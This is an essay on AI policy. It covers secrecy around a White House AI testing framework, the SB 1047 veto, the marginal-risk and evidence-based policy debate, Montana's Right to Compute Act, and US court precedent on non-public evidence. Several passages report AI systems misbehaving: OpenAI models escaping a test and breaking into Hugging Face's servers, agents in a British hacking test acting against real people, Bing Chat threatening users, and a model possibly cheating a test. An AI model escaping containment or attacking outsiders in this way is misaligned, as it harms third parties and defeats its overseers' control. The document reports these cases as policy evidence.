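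None of this requires a secret framework. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there "may be good reasons to classify the benchmark" but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The benchmark is a set of tasks and a way of scoring them, while the procedure sets out who decides whether a model is covered, what the developer must hand over, how long the review takes, who gets early access and whether anyone can appeal. An attacker would gain little from knowing most of that, and officials could black out the exceptions, such as where the government stores a model and how it guards it.

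The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument. It accepts that evaluations should not reveal anything useful for a cyberattack, but wants "specific, targeted restrictions" and sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. It argues that the purpose of a government evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and that if the public doesn't know who the evaluators are or what they assumed, it has to trust both the company and the White House. It adds that secrecy could lead people to suspect cronyism, whether the government approves a model or blocks it.

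Cato may be judging the framework against a goal it was not designed to meet. The order concerns the protection of critical infrastructure and government systems, and the White House said when Trump signed it that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS. A programme that gives defenders time to patch their software could succeed without reassuring anyone. Cato's objection is much stronger where the framework affects who may use a model and when, because those decisions affect people who have no part in making them.

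The AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised the broadest protest, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The 26 other signatories include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some portions, but they want it to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure, partly because Congress is considering its own AI legislation and partly because rules shown only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. A small developer that hasn't seen the definition of a covered model can't tell whether its next product will count as one.

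According to people who spoke to Mitchell, officials have defended withholding the whole document on the grounds of national security and because the framework is still changing. The argument that the framework is still changing is weak, because agencies regularly publish drafts for comment, and the centre was doing so with its own guidance that autumn. The national security argument would be more convincing if the government had released even a redacted version, but it says that no part of the seven pages can be separated out and released.

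### Two orders from one administration

In May 2025 the same president, in his *Restoring Gold Standard Science* order, told agencies to publish the evidence behind influential science and to notify the White House science office before withholding a scientific model as internal deliberations. In October 2026 that office was one of the four that withheld the AI framework, citing internal deliberations as one reason. Its director, Michael Kratsios, had written the guidance on scientific transparency and was one of the two officials Budd asked to let CAISI publish.

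| | 2025 order on science | 2026 order on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Default for the government's own findings | Publish the data and analysis, where practicable | Classify the cyber benchmarking process and share assessments "as appropriate" |
| Reason given | The public should be able to check the science behind decisions | Advanced AI raises national-security considerations |
| Who decides on exceptions | Agency heads and White House officials | The agencies running the process |
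| Can outsiders enforce it? | No | No |

The two orders don't legally conflict, because the 2025 order makes exceptions for national security and the AI framework is a set of procedures, not a scientific study. But the main argument for the 2025 order is that people affected by a decision should be able to see the basis for it, and that argument applies at least as well to an AI company whose product has been taken off the market.

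The orders give officials discretion over how much weight to give closed evidence. If a classified test found that a model could shut down hospital networks, one official could discount the finding because its data are closed, while another could treat it as a national-security matter outside the 2025 order and give it full weight. Officials could use this discretion to deregulate, by discounting closed studies that favour regulation and then closing their own findings on AI, and the AI order does begin by praising the removal of "bureaucratic constraints" on developers. But ten days after issuing it, the same administration took one of the strictest actions any government has taken against an AI model, which is hard to reconcile with a single deregulatory plan.

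### How secrecy could weaken regulation, or make it harder to contest

Secrecy can weaken later regulation because legislators can't make much use of a finding they can't cite. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they can't normally repeat them in a public debate, and most state legislators have no clearance to attend one. Companies can still publish their own results, so if a developer reports that its model is safe and a classified test finds otherwise, the public record contains only the developer's report. In a lawsuit over a regulation, judges may be able to read classified material privately, but the agency would have to be willing to rely on it.

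Congress faced a version of this problem in September. The June order had led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which companies and the government coordinate the repair of software flaws. It appears to depend on a law, due to expire on 30 September, that shields companies from liability when they share information. A senior official had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Protect Democracy complained that Congress had to decide on the extension without seeing the terms on which companies took part. The list of withheld records from October contains no document described as setting out those terms, so they may not have been written down in a form that anyone could request.

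Legislators have other evidence. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of what the agents did. AISI's reports are also public. But OpenAI invited the evaluators, and AISI works with companies on a voluntary basis. A legislature that relies on these sources therefore depends on the cooperation of companies it may want to regulate. Government testing could have reduced that dependence.

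The same secrecy can support restrictions that outsiders can't contest. After the June directive, the government restored access to Mythos 5 first for a limited group of trusted partners. According to Protect Democracy, it has published neither their names nor the criteria for choosing them. A hospital or software firm left off the list would not know why. Researchers would have no test results to examine, so they could not check whether officials had overstated the model's danger or restored access too soon.

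Developers are in a better position, since the largest have seen the framework and can negotiate. Section 3 doesn't compel them to accept the review, but a company that has watched a competitor lose access to its own market in ninety minutes may decide that refusing would be unwise. Cato warns that the arrangement could become as prescriptive as licensing. A licensing law would at least have published criteria, and a rejected applicant could argue that it had met them.

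## Have demands for evidence already been used against AI regulation?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice have no public-data or reproducibility rule for evidence about AI risk. A 2025 Montana law makes it hard to restrict computing, but it doesn't limit which studies can be used as evidence. The closest thing to such a rule is the 2025 executive order on gold standard science, which covers the AI research that federal agencies use but makes open data only one factor in how much weight a study gets. A state agency or a smaller country may have gone further.

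Opponents of AI regulation have mostly argued that the evidence of serious harm, whether public or not, is insufficient to justify binding rules.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down an electricity grid, and to take reasonable steps to prevent such harm. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Google, the open-source group Mozilla and eight of California's Democrats in Congress among the opponents.

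One of the eight was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she told the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also objected that the bill tied developers' liability to guidance that did not yet exist, and that developers had no standardised test to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a "critical harm". She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

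Her first objection relied on a paper about open models, whose authors had found too little research to say how much risk those models added. They had not found that the risk was small, and SB 1047 also covered closed models. Her second objection was stronger, because a company can't reliably comply with a standard that nobody has written.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that developers themselves acknowledged the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that their models could pose a threat by helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Wiener also cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected AI to be able to create novel pathogens soon. On standards, he pointed to draft guidance that NIST had just issued, and warned that legislators who waited for complete clarity would never pass anything. His evidence,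 largely experts' forecasts and companies' accounts of their own models, made the danger plausible but could not show how likely a catastrophe was or when one might happen.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would have applied strict standards to a large model doing something trivial and missed a small, specialised model that might be more dangerous.

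Training cost is a crude measure of danger, but better measures would have to come from testing. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to do some testing. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any implication that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a doubtful example of using evidence standards to deregulate. He didn't exclude or discount any particular study, and he might have vetoed the bill over its size threshold alone. A year later, California passed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

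### Marginal risk

The paper Lofgren cited was *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It defines the marginal risk of an open model as how much the model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already create. If two attacks a year would succeed without the model and three would succeed with it, the marginal risk is one attack a year, even if the attackers used the model in all three.

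*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a report of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises the six steps of their test:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

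Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that earlier studies of most of them had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They considered that risk low in some areas, such as automatically finding software flaws, but expected it to change as models and defences did. The risk from software flaws has since changed a great deal, because by 2026 the best closed models could find and exploit serious flaws on their own, and open models were only months behind.

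The test is sensible because without a baseline, people will blame AI for dangers that already existed and may restrict open models for no benefit.

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, soon adopted the idea in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which followed a consultation that drew 332 comments. NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open models nor showed that restrictions would never be warranted. It wanted the government to monitor the risks, if appropriate by compelling audits and disclosures, and to prepare to act. Lofgren cited the report as a reason not to restrict open models, which accurately reflected its conclusion in 2024. But NTIA also warned that evidence justifying a restriction might arise only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. Once an open model is released,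 a restriction would come too late, because the developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

The choice of baseline is another difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one. If each new model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by 5% of its previous level, no single release looks important, but the chance roughly doubles after 14 releases. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each model's risk with the risk at a fixed date.

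Researchers still haven't done much of the work that the test requires. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. Even a good comparison at release can't show how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain a model in ways that weaken its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the extra risk from open models as unclear.

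In 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, turned a research method into a condition for regulating. He argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Under this condition, if nobody has to measure those risks, companies can prevent new regulation by not measuring them.

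### The right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) sets a demanding test for state and local restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources, including hardware, software and machine learning, for lawful purposes. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act's examples include preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. They don't include catastrophic risk, but the list is open-ended.

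The wording resembles that of strict scrutiny, the hardest test that US courts apply to laws restricting constitutional rights. Courts usually uphold an economic regulation if the government had a rational reason for it, and the challenger has to show that it didn't. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that publishes model bills for state legislators, says this kind of law "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government".

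Suppose a Montana agency banned the use of an AI model because it could help people attack hospital networks. If a user sued, the state would have to show that the danger was serious and that no milder measure would be enough. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the state would lose. The Act doesn't bar confidential evidence, but the state would first have to obtain it. The developer might hold the best evidence and have no duty to share it, because the Act leaves trade-secret law unchanged. If the federal government had classified its own tests, the state might not be able to use those either.

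The Act does not override federal law, and a later legislature could amend it. It protects against restrictions that infringe rights to property and free expression. A duty to report incidents leaves everyone free to use their computers, so a court might decide that the Act does not cover it. The Act itself also requires anyone who uses an AI system both to help control critical infrastructure and to make consequential decisions to write a reasonable risk management policy, though only after putting the system into use.

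Supporters see the high bar as the purpose of these laws. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) compares the laws to protections for free speech and the press, and argues that expansive regulation would raise costs and slow progress. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which campaigns for local governments' powers, answers that "your right ends when someone else's right begins", and gives the ban on indoor smoking as an example.

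Other states have been slow to follow. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) reported in May on bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, apparently based on ALEC's model. Only Montana had enacted such a law by then. By June, New Hampshire's bill had failed and been sent for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Ohio's bill cleared a House committee on 10 June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but had not passed either chamber.

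### Should regulation wait for evidence?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* proposes a similar test for all AI regulation. Regulators must first demonstrate that a problem exists, and neither assertions nor "a few isolated examples" are enough. The problem should be substantial and typically systemic. The institute draws these principles from decades of White House guidance on regulation, and reasonably argues that legislators who misunderstand a problem may make it worse. The test is workable for a common harm, such as biased hiring software, because cases accumulate. For a rare catastrophe, however, the first example could be the disaster that the regulation was supposed to prevent. The institute accepts that existential risks deserve careful evaluation, but would still require regulators to demonstrate the problem first.

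Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating makes the evidence harder to get. They think existing research is biased towards risks that are easy to study and that companies are willing to discuss. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

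A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even with a 28% chance of disaster on every flight, a shuttle would complete nine flights in a row about one time in 20. So the record could not rule out that the shuttle was very dangerous, and engineers who had studied its parts had better reasons for concern.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. For process regulation they think it is a reason to act, because the regulation would produce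 the missing knowledge. They propose 15 goals:

| Type | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public institutions | Government institutes that study AI risks and evaluate systems |
| Documents from developers | Registration of frontier models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
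| Use of those documents | Redacted versions for the public and full ones for the authorities; power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers |
| Other measures | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the goals and partly met five, while the United States fully met only the first goal. California and New York have since adopted versions of several others.

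The requirement to write things down matters because companies otherwise have a reason to avoid doing so. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help an opposing lawyer in court. A company that follows such advice will have less evidence to disclose when a regulator asks for it.

The main target of Casper and colleagues is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Bommasani's group wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed to classify the risks, study the marginal risk of each, classify the possible policies, and draw up a blueprint matching policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues find these milestones easy to agree with but too vague to act on, and fear that opponents of regulation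 could use them to delay it. They also fairly criticize the article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

In 2025, Bommasani's group answered much of the criticism about vagueness. It wrote that policy should speed up the production of evidence, and recommended that governments encourage testing before release, monitor harms after release, require large companies to disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers from legal action when they probe a model in good faith. It also acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited uncertainty to delay regulation.

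The two groups therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want governments to legislate for disclosure and independent scrutiny now, and both think weak evidence can be a reason to hold back on the most restrictive measures. They disagree more about method. Bommasani's group treats marginal risk as central and is wary of relying on thresholds of computing power or cost to decide which companies a law covers. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process regulation, because a company covered by mistake would only have to do some unnecessary paperwork.

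SB 1047 combined both kinds of regulation. Its testing requirement regulated process, but developers would also have had to take reasonable steps against any risks the tests found, which could have meant not releasing a model. Under Casper and colleagues' distinction, weak evidence was a reasonable objection to requiring those steps but a poor objection to requiring tests.

A 2024 essay in the newsletter Transformer suggests using if-then commitments to settle in advance how much evidence is enough. Developers agree that if a model shows a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. For example, a model that could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons might need safeguards that a determined user could not get round, and security that would keep terrorists from stealing its weights. The protections aren't required until a test shows the capability, so sceptics give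 up little by agreeing. The essay suggests that people who call for evidence-based policy should name the capabilities that would trigger protections. Having them do so is a good way to tell a demand for evidence from a refusal to regulate, although it depends on tests that are hard to design and that outsiders often can't check.

### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook" of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess the sources. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter about AI by Lofgren and other members of Congress.

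The similarity is striking, but sincere and insincere requests for evidence sound alike. Historians can use the tobacco archive to tell them apart, but they have no equivalent archive for AI companies. Nothing in the exercise suggests that Lofgren was insincere.

The stronger parallels concern incentives. As with tobacco, companies that would bear the cost of regulation pay for much of the research. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. The figure indicates how many researchers the companies could influence, but it doesn't show that anyone's results changed. *Smokescreen* also cites reports that Meta had submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark and released a different version.

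The comparison with tobacco fails in other ways. Tobacco companies disputed the cause of deaths that doctors could already count, whereas the dispute over catastrophic AI risk is about deaths that have not happened. Sceptics of that risk therefore have a stronger case for doubt than the tobacco companies had. AI also has large benefits that needless regulation would reduce, so a regulator should require a higher probability of harm before acting than it would for tobacco.

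AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco companies, which spent decades denying that their products were dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic publish warnings about their own products, and OpenAI has published a technical report on its models' attack on another company. Still, these companies choose most of what they disclose, and outsiders often can't tell how many incidents go unreported.

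Both Hiscott and Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green's remark applies when the government has to supply the proof, as in Montana, but "always" is too strong. Regulators demand proof from drug companies before a medicine goes on sale, and this delays the medicine rather than regulation.

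### Could companies gain by exaggerating the danger?

A company's warning about AI may serve its own interests, so it may lack the credibility that an admission against interest usually has. Hiscott describes a cynical reading in which industry leaders stress the risks to present themselves as the only people who can manage them, and so gain more control over their own oversight. Regulation can also hurt a large company's smaller rivals more than it hurts the company itself. If a licence cost $5 million a year in staff and testing, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million.

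The worry has some basis in fact. Wiener notes in his letter that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licensing advanced models, which Wiener considered too invasive for SB 1047. Developers of open models can't monitor users or withdraw a model, so a claim that only closely supervised AI is safe favours their closed competitors. Lofgren feared that companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what others did with them. Kapoor and colleagues list less concentrated markets among the benefits of open models.

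SB 1047 fits the theory badly, because Google opposed it and its $100 million threshold exempted most small developers. But a regulator that accepts a company's secret evidence of danger without checking it could protect that company from competition. Independent assessments, which Casper and colleagues recommend, would help guard against exaggerated warnings as well as exaggerated claims of safety. A public-data rule would also stop a regulator from relying on false alarms based on secret evidence, but it would rule out true ones too.

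### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Incidents are harder to exaggerate than private test results when someone outside the company can confirm them. Outsiders could confirm what happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers and when agents in the British government's hacking test acted against real people and organisations.

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 could say that nobody had seen an advanced model attack outsiders without being told to, but they can't say that now. The British runs also partly answer the Competitive Enterprise Institute's objection to isolated examples, since agents misbehaved in about 8% of them. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the testers had loosened the safeguards and given the agents a hacking task.

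Lofgren's narrower statement still holds. Neither incident caused anything like mass casualties, and neither has any bearing on whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon. The incidents also provide little evidence about marginal risk, since human hackers break into companies every day. To estimate how much AI adds, researchers would need to know how often such attacks would have succeeded without it. The scale of the harm remains speculative, though AISI's Zero Energy results have since made it less so for cyberattacks.

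The incidents also complicate the case for process regulation, because both happened during tests. A law that makes developers test for dangerous capabilities can therefore put outsiders at risk. Casper and colleagues treat the downside of such requirements as mostly paperwork. That may be true of a requirement to register a model, but a requirement to test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off should come with rules for containing the model.

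## Would an AI regulation based on non-public evidence survive in court?

A company that loses business because of an AI regulation will probably sue, and judges will then examine the regulator's evidence. US courts don't require all of that evidence to be public, but an agency that holds the crucial data and won't show them to anyone is likely to lose. The leading cases concern cement, radio, airline seats and air pollution, so any prediction about a private test of an AI model is an inference from them.

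### When the agency has the data

In 1971 the EPA limited dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. It had to show that plants could meet the limit, and it relied partly on its own tests at two plants. Manufacturers didn't get the details of those tests until April 1972, four months after the EPA adopted the limit. An engineer who reviewed them for one manufacturer calculated that the first plant had emitted about 0.404 pounds per ton, which was above the limit and twice the EPA's figure of 0.202.

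The court gave the EPA a chance to answer him, but the agency only added his analysis to the file. In *Portland Cement Association v. William D. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the rule back for a proper response. It held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. But critics must explain why an alleged mistake could have affected the result.

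The D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Inc. v. FCC* (2008) applied the same principle to studies that an agency had partly published. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote rules for internet service over electric power lines, whose signals can disrupt amateur radio. It relied on five field studies by its own engineers, but released them only after adopting the rules, and with parts blacked out. The FCC said the hidden parts were internal communications that it had not relied on. The judges read those parts privately and found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and conclusions about the methods.

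The court ordered the FCC to release the full studies for comment, because the agency could not use the parts of a study it liked and hide the rest. The court called its holding narrow and noted that the FCC had suggested no other need for confidentiality. The case therefore doesn't settle what an agency must do when the withheld pages contain trade secrets or dangerous information.

One dispute was about how quickly the signals fade. The FCC assumed that they weaken by 40 decibels, to a hundredth of their strength, each time the distance grows tenfold. The radio amateurs had British studies that suggested 20 decibels, or a tenth. The FCC later released in full a study that, according to the amateurs' association, ARRL, concluded that emissions showed "virtually no decay" 230 metres from the point where the signal entered the line. This was a single finding about particular equipment, and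 in 2011 the FCC kept its 40-decibel assumption. But the finding was directly relevant to the dispute, and the amateurs had been unable to cite it before the release.

Brett Kavanaugh, one of the three judges, agreed to the disclosure order only because earlier decisions bound him. He wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to disclose their studies. In 1978 the Supreme Court had told judges not to impose procedures beyond those in the Act. Kavanaugh has sat on the Supreme Court since 2018, and if the Court adopted his view, agencies could withhold much more during the comment period.

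His colleague David Tatel relied on a different part of the Act, which requires courts to review "the whole record". Judges can't do that if an agency has cut out the unfavourable parts. So even if the Supreme Court ended the duty to disclose studies for comment, an agency would probably still have to show them to the judges.

For now, the D.C. Circuit still enforces the duty. The court vacated the window-cord rule in 2023 partly because the Consumer Product Safety Commission had not met it. The Commission had given the manufacturers about a third of its incident reports in "heavily redacted form", according to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, and the court found this insufficient.

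The closest precedent for a private AI evaluation is the D.C. Circuit's 2017 decision in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*. A passenger group asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set minimum seat sizes, arguing that cramped rows could slow an evacuation. The FAA refused, saying that evacuation tests had succeeded with rows 28 and 29 inches apart. It called the tests proprietary and would not file them, even under seal or in redacted form. Its lawyer did not know whether the tests had included larger passengers.

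Courts rarely overturn a refusal to regulate, but this one sent the FAA's decision back, writing, "We cannot affirm the sufficiency of what we cannot see." It accepted that an agency may sometimes keep confidential business information out of the public record if it discloses as much as it can, but the FAA had given no good reason for withholding everything. The case shows that the duty to disclose can also work against deregulation. An agency that refused to regulate an AI model because of secret tests showing it was safe would face the same objection.

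The same group later lost a Freedom of Information Act case. It had requested the documents the FAA relied on when it let Boeing's 737 MAX fly again after two crashes killed 346 people. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023), the D.C. Circuit let the agency withhold them because the Act exempts confidential commercial information. Someone may therefore have a better chance of seeing a developer's test results by challenging a decision based on them than by requesting them under the Act.

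### When the agency never had the data

The companies that challenged the EPA's 1997 limits on soot wanted the raw data behind several key studies. In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit (2002) ruled that the EPA didn't have to publish that data. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to publish the data and documents on which a proposed rule "relies", and the EPA had relied on the published studies, not on their raw data. The challengers had not claimed that they couldn't get the studies, or that the studies had been improperly published or reviewed. The judges also agreed with the EPA that a general duty to publish raw data would be impractical.

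In *Coalition of Battery Recyclers Association v. EPA*, the challengers asked for much less, only the data from a 2005 study by Bruce Lanphear and colleagues, which they said contained errors. The EPA had limited lead in the air to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, to keep exposed children from losing more than two IQ points on average. It described the Lanphear study as the most compelling evidence of harm at low exposures.

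The D.C. Circuit (2010) ruled that asking for one study's data instead of several made no difference. It also found that the EPA had answered the criticisms. The known errors did not affect the results the EPA had used, and other researchers had reanalysed the data and confirmed the main pattern. The challengers also cited the regulation that implements the Shelby Amendment, under which the EPA must request data from researchers it has funded, but the judges held that their lawyer had raised it too late, in rebuttal at oral argument.

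| Case | What the challengers wanted | Did the agency have it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement kilns (1973) | Details of the EPA's own tests | Yes, but it released them late | EPA had to answer the criticisms |
| Power-line internet (2008) | Hidden parts of the FCC's own studies | Yes | FCC had to release them for comment |
| Airline seats (2017) | Evacuation tests | Yes | FAA had to reconsider |
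| Soot (2002) | Raw data behind published studies | Generally not | EPA won |
| Lead (2010) | Raw data behind one published study | No | EPA won |

The cases differ in whether the agency had the missing material, and in whether it relied on that material or on someone else's published account of it. The judges in the lead case made this distinction themselves, noting that nobody had accused the EPA of having the data and leaving them out.

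This gives agencies an incentive to check less of the evidence. An AI regulator that reads only an evaluator's published report may have to disclose less than one that also obtains and checks the full logs. A regulator that relied only on the report could still lose in court if the report did not support its decision.

### Can anyone enforce the Information Quality Act?

ABR (2016), a battery recyclers' group, writes that it used the Information Quality Act's correction-request procedure to ask the EPA for the Lanphear data and an explanation of the methods. In March 2009 the agency put the request aside because of the lawsuit over the lead limit, although ABR was not a party to that suit.

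ABR would have had trouble forcing the EPA to reply. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), the federal appeals court in Virginia ruled that the act creates no right to correct information. Salt producers and the US Chamber of Commerce had sought data from a government-funded trial on salt and blood pressure, and the court held that without such a right they had no injury it could remedy. Other courts have generally agreed, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

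A developer may not even be able to request correction of a secret AI test. NIST, which houses the government's AI testing centre, handles such requests under guidelines that cover information it releases to the public and exclude information meant only for use within the government. The developer would have to wait until an agency cited the results in public, and could then make the same criticisms in its comments on the regulation. The agency would have to answer any significant criticisms, and a court could enforce that duty.

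### Classified evidence

Courts have been more willing to accept secrecy when national security is involved. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. He acted after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that before taking Ralls's property, the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence, and let it respond.

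Judges may also uphold a decision after privately reading classified evidence that the losing side never sees. The D.C. Circuit did this in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), letting the government revoke two foreign pilots' US licences on security grounds. But judges often prefer not to rely on such evidence. In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The government had submitted classified material, but the court based its ruling on the public record. The Supreme Court also upheld the law on the public record in January 2025.

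The TikTok case concerned an act of Congress, which needs no rulemaking record, and the other two cases concerned decisions about particular people or companies. None settles how far an agency may rely on classified evidence to support a general regulation that the public has a right to comment on. The agency might claim the exemption from public comment for military and foreign affairs functions. The exemption would be easier to justify for a model built for the armed forces than for one sold to the public.

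### A hypothetical AI regulation under present law

In a hypothetical case, Congress has given an agency power to restrict AI models that pose an unreasonable risk of serious cyberattacks. A contractor for the agency tests a closed model on a simulated hospital network with the model's safeguards off. The model takes over the network in 18 of 20 attempts. The agency then limits models with that level of skill to approved customers.

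It publishes the score and a two-page summary. It withholds the logs, which contain usable methods of attack, and the design of the network, which it wants to use again. It also withholds the developer's description of the model's safeguards, which is a trade secret. The developer then sues.

The agency can cite the test, since no general rule of US law excludes non-public evidence. It must cite it in its published reasons, because its lawyers can't substitute new reasons in court. But because the agency commissioned the test, holds the logs and based its decision on the result, its situation looks much more like the power-line and airline-seat cases than the soot case.

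The developer would argue that nobody can comment usefully on a score of 18 out of 20 without seeing the logs. The contractor might have given the model too much access at the start, as AISI accidentally did in its Zero Energy test, or the model might have cheated. These are good arguments because the developer can say what the logs might show and how that could change the result. Its complaint about the safeguards document is weak because it wrote the document itself. A hospital that had lost access to the model could make that complaint more convincingly.

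A better summary would help the agency a great deal. It could give the model version, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the starting access, the scoring rules and known faults without revealing how to carry out an attack. The agency could also let the developer's lawyers and independent experts read the logs during the comment period if they agreed to keep them confidential. A court can later order similar access through a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it, but by then the agency has already made its decision.

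Letting judges inspect the evidence privately would avoid the FAA's mistake of asking a court to trust tests it could not see, but it would not give the public a chance to comment. In the power-line case, the judges had read the pages the FCC had withheld and still ordered the agency to release them.

If the agency provided a detailed summary, access for experts and a sealed copy for the court, it would probably have a good chance of winning on disclosure. If it provided only the two-page summary, it would probably lose. The rule could still survive a loss, because a court may send it back to the agency for more explanation without cancelling it, as happened in the power-line case.

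Some laws forbid an agency from publishing certain information it holds. The D.C. Circuit (2024) describes the main law on industrial chemicals as barring the EPA from revealing a chemical's specific identity once a company has properly claimed and justified confidentiality. A similar provision in an AI law would give the agency a sound reason to withhold a developer's secrets, but not to withhold the rest of the evaluation.

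The agency could avoid most of this dispute by relying on published tests, such as AISI's, instead of the private one. It would then be in much the same position as the EPA in the soot case.

The agency would still have to show that its evidence was sufficient. A simulation in which nobody defends the network might not prove that a real hospital is in danger. Judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions, and in the soot case they did not require the EPA to measure the risk precisely, because Congress had asked for "an adequate margin of safety". If the AI law made the agency prove that benefits justified costs, as the consumer safety law did for window cords, a single test would be much less likely to be enough.

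### The same regulation under the 2025 science order

The White House order on gold standard science would change little in court. Its requirement to publish influential science would probably cover the hospital test, but its exceptions for security and business secrets would still let the agency cite the test and withhold most of the same material.

It would also have to document the uncertainties in the test, so it should explain in its summary how the lack of defenders might affect the result. But the order doesn't require agencies to disclose the risk models they use to choose enforcement targets. If the agency used a formula to decide which developers to investigate, it could keep the formula secret.

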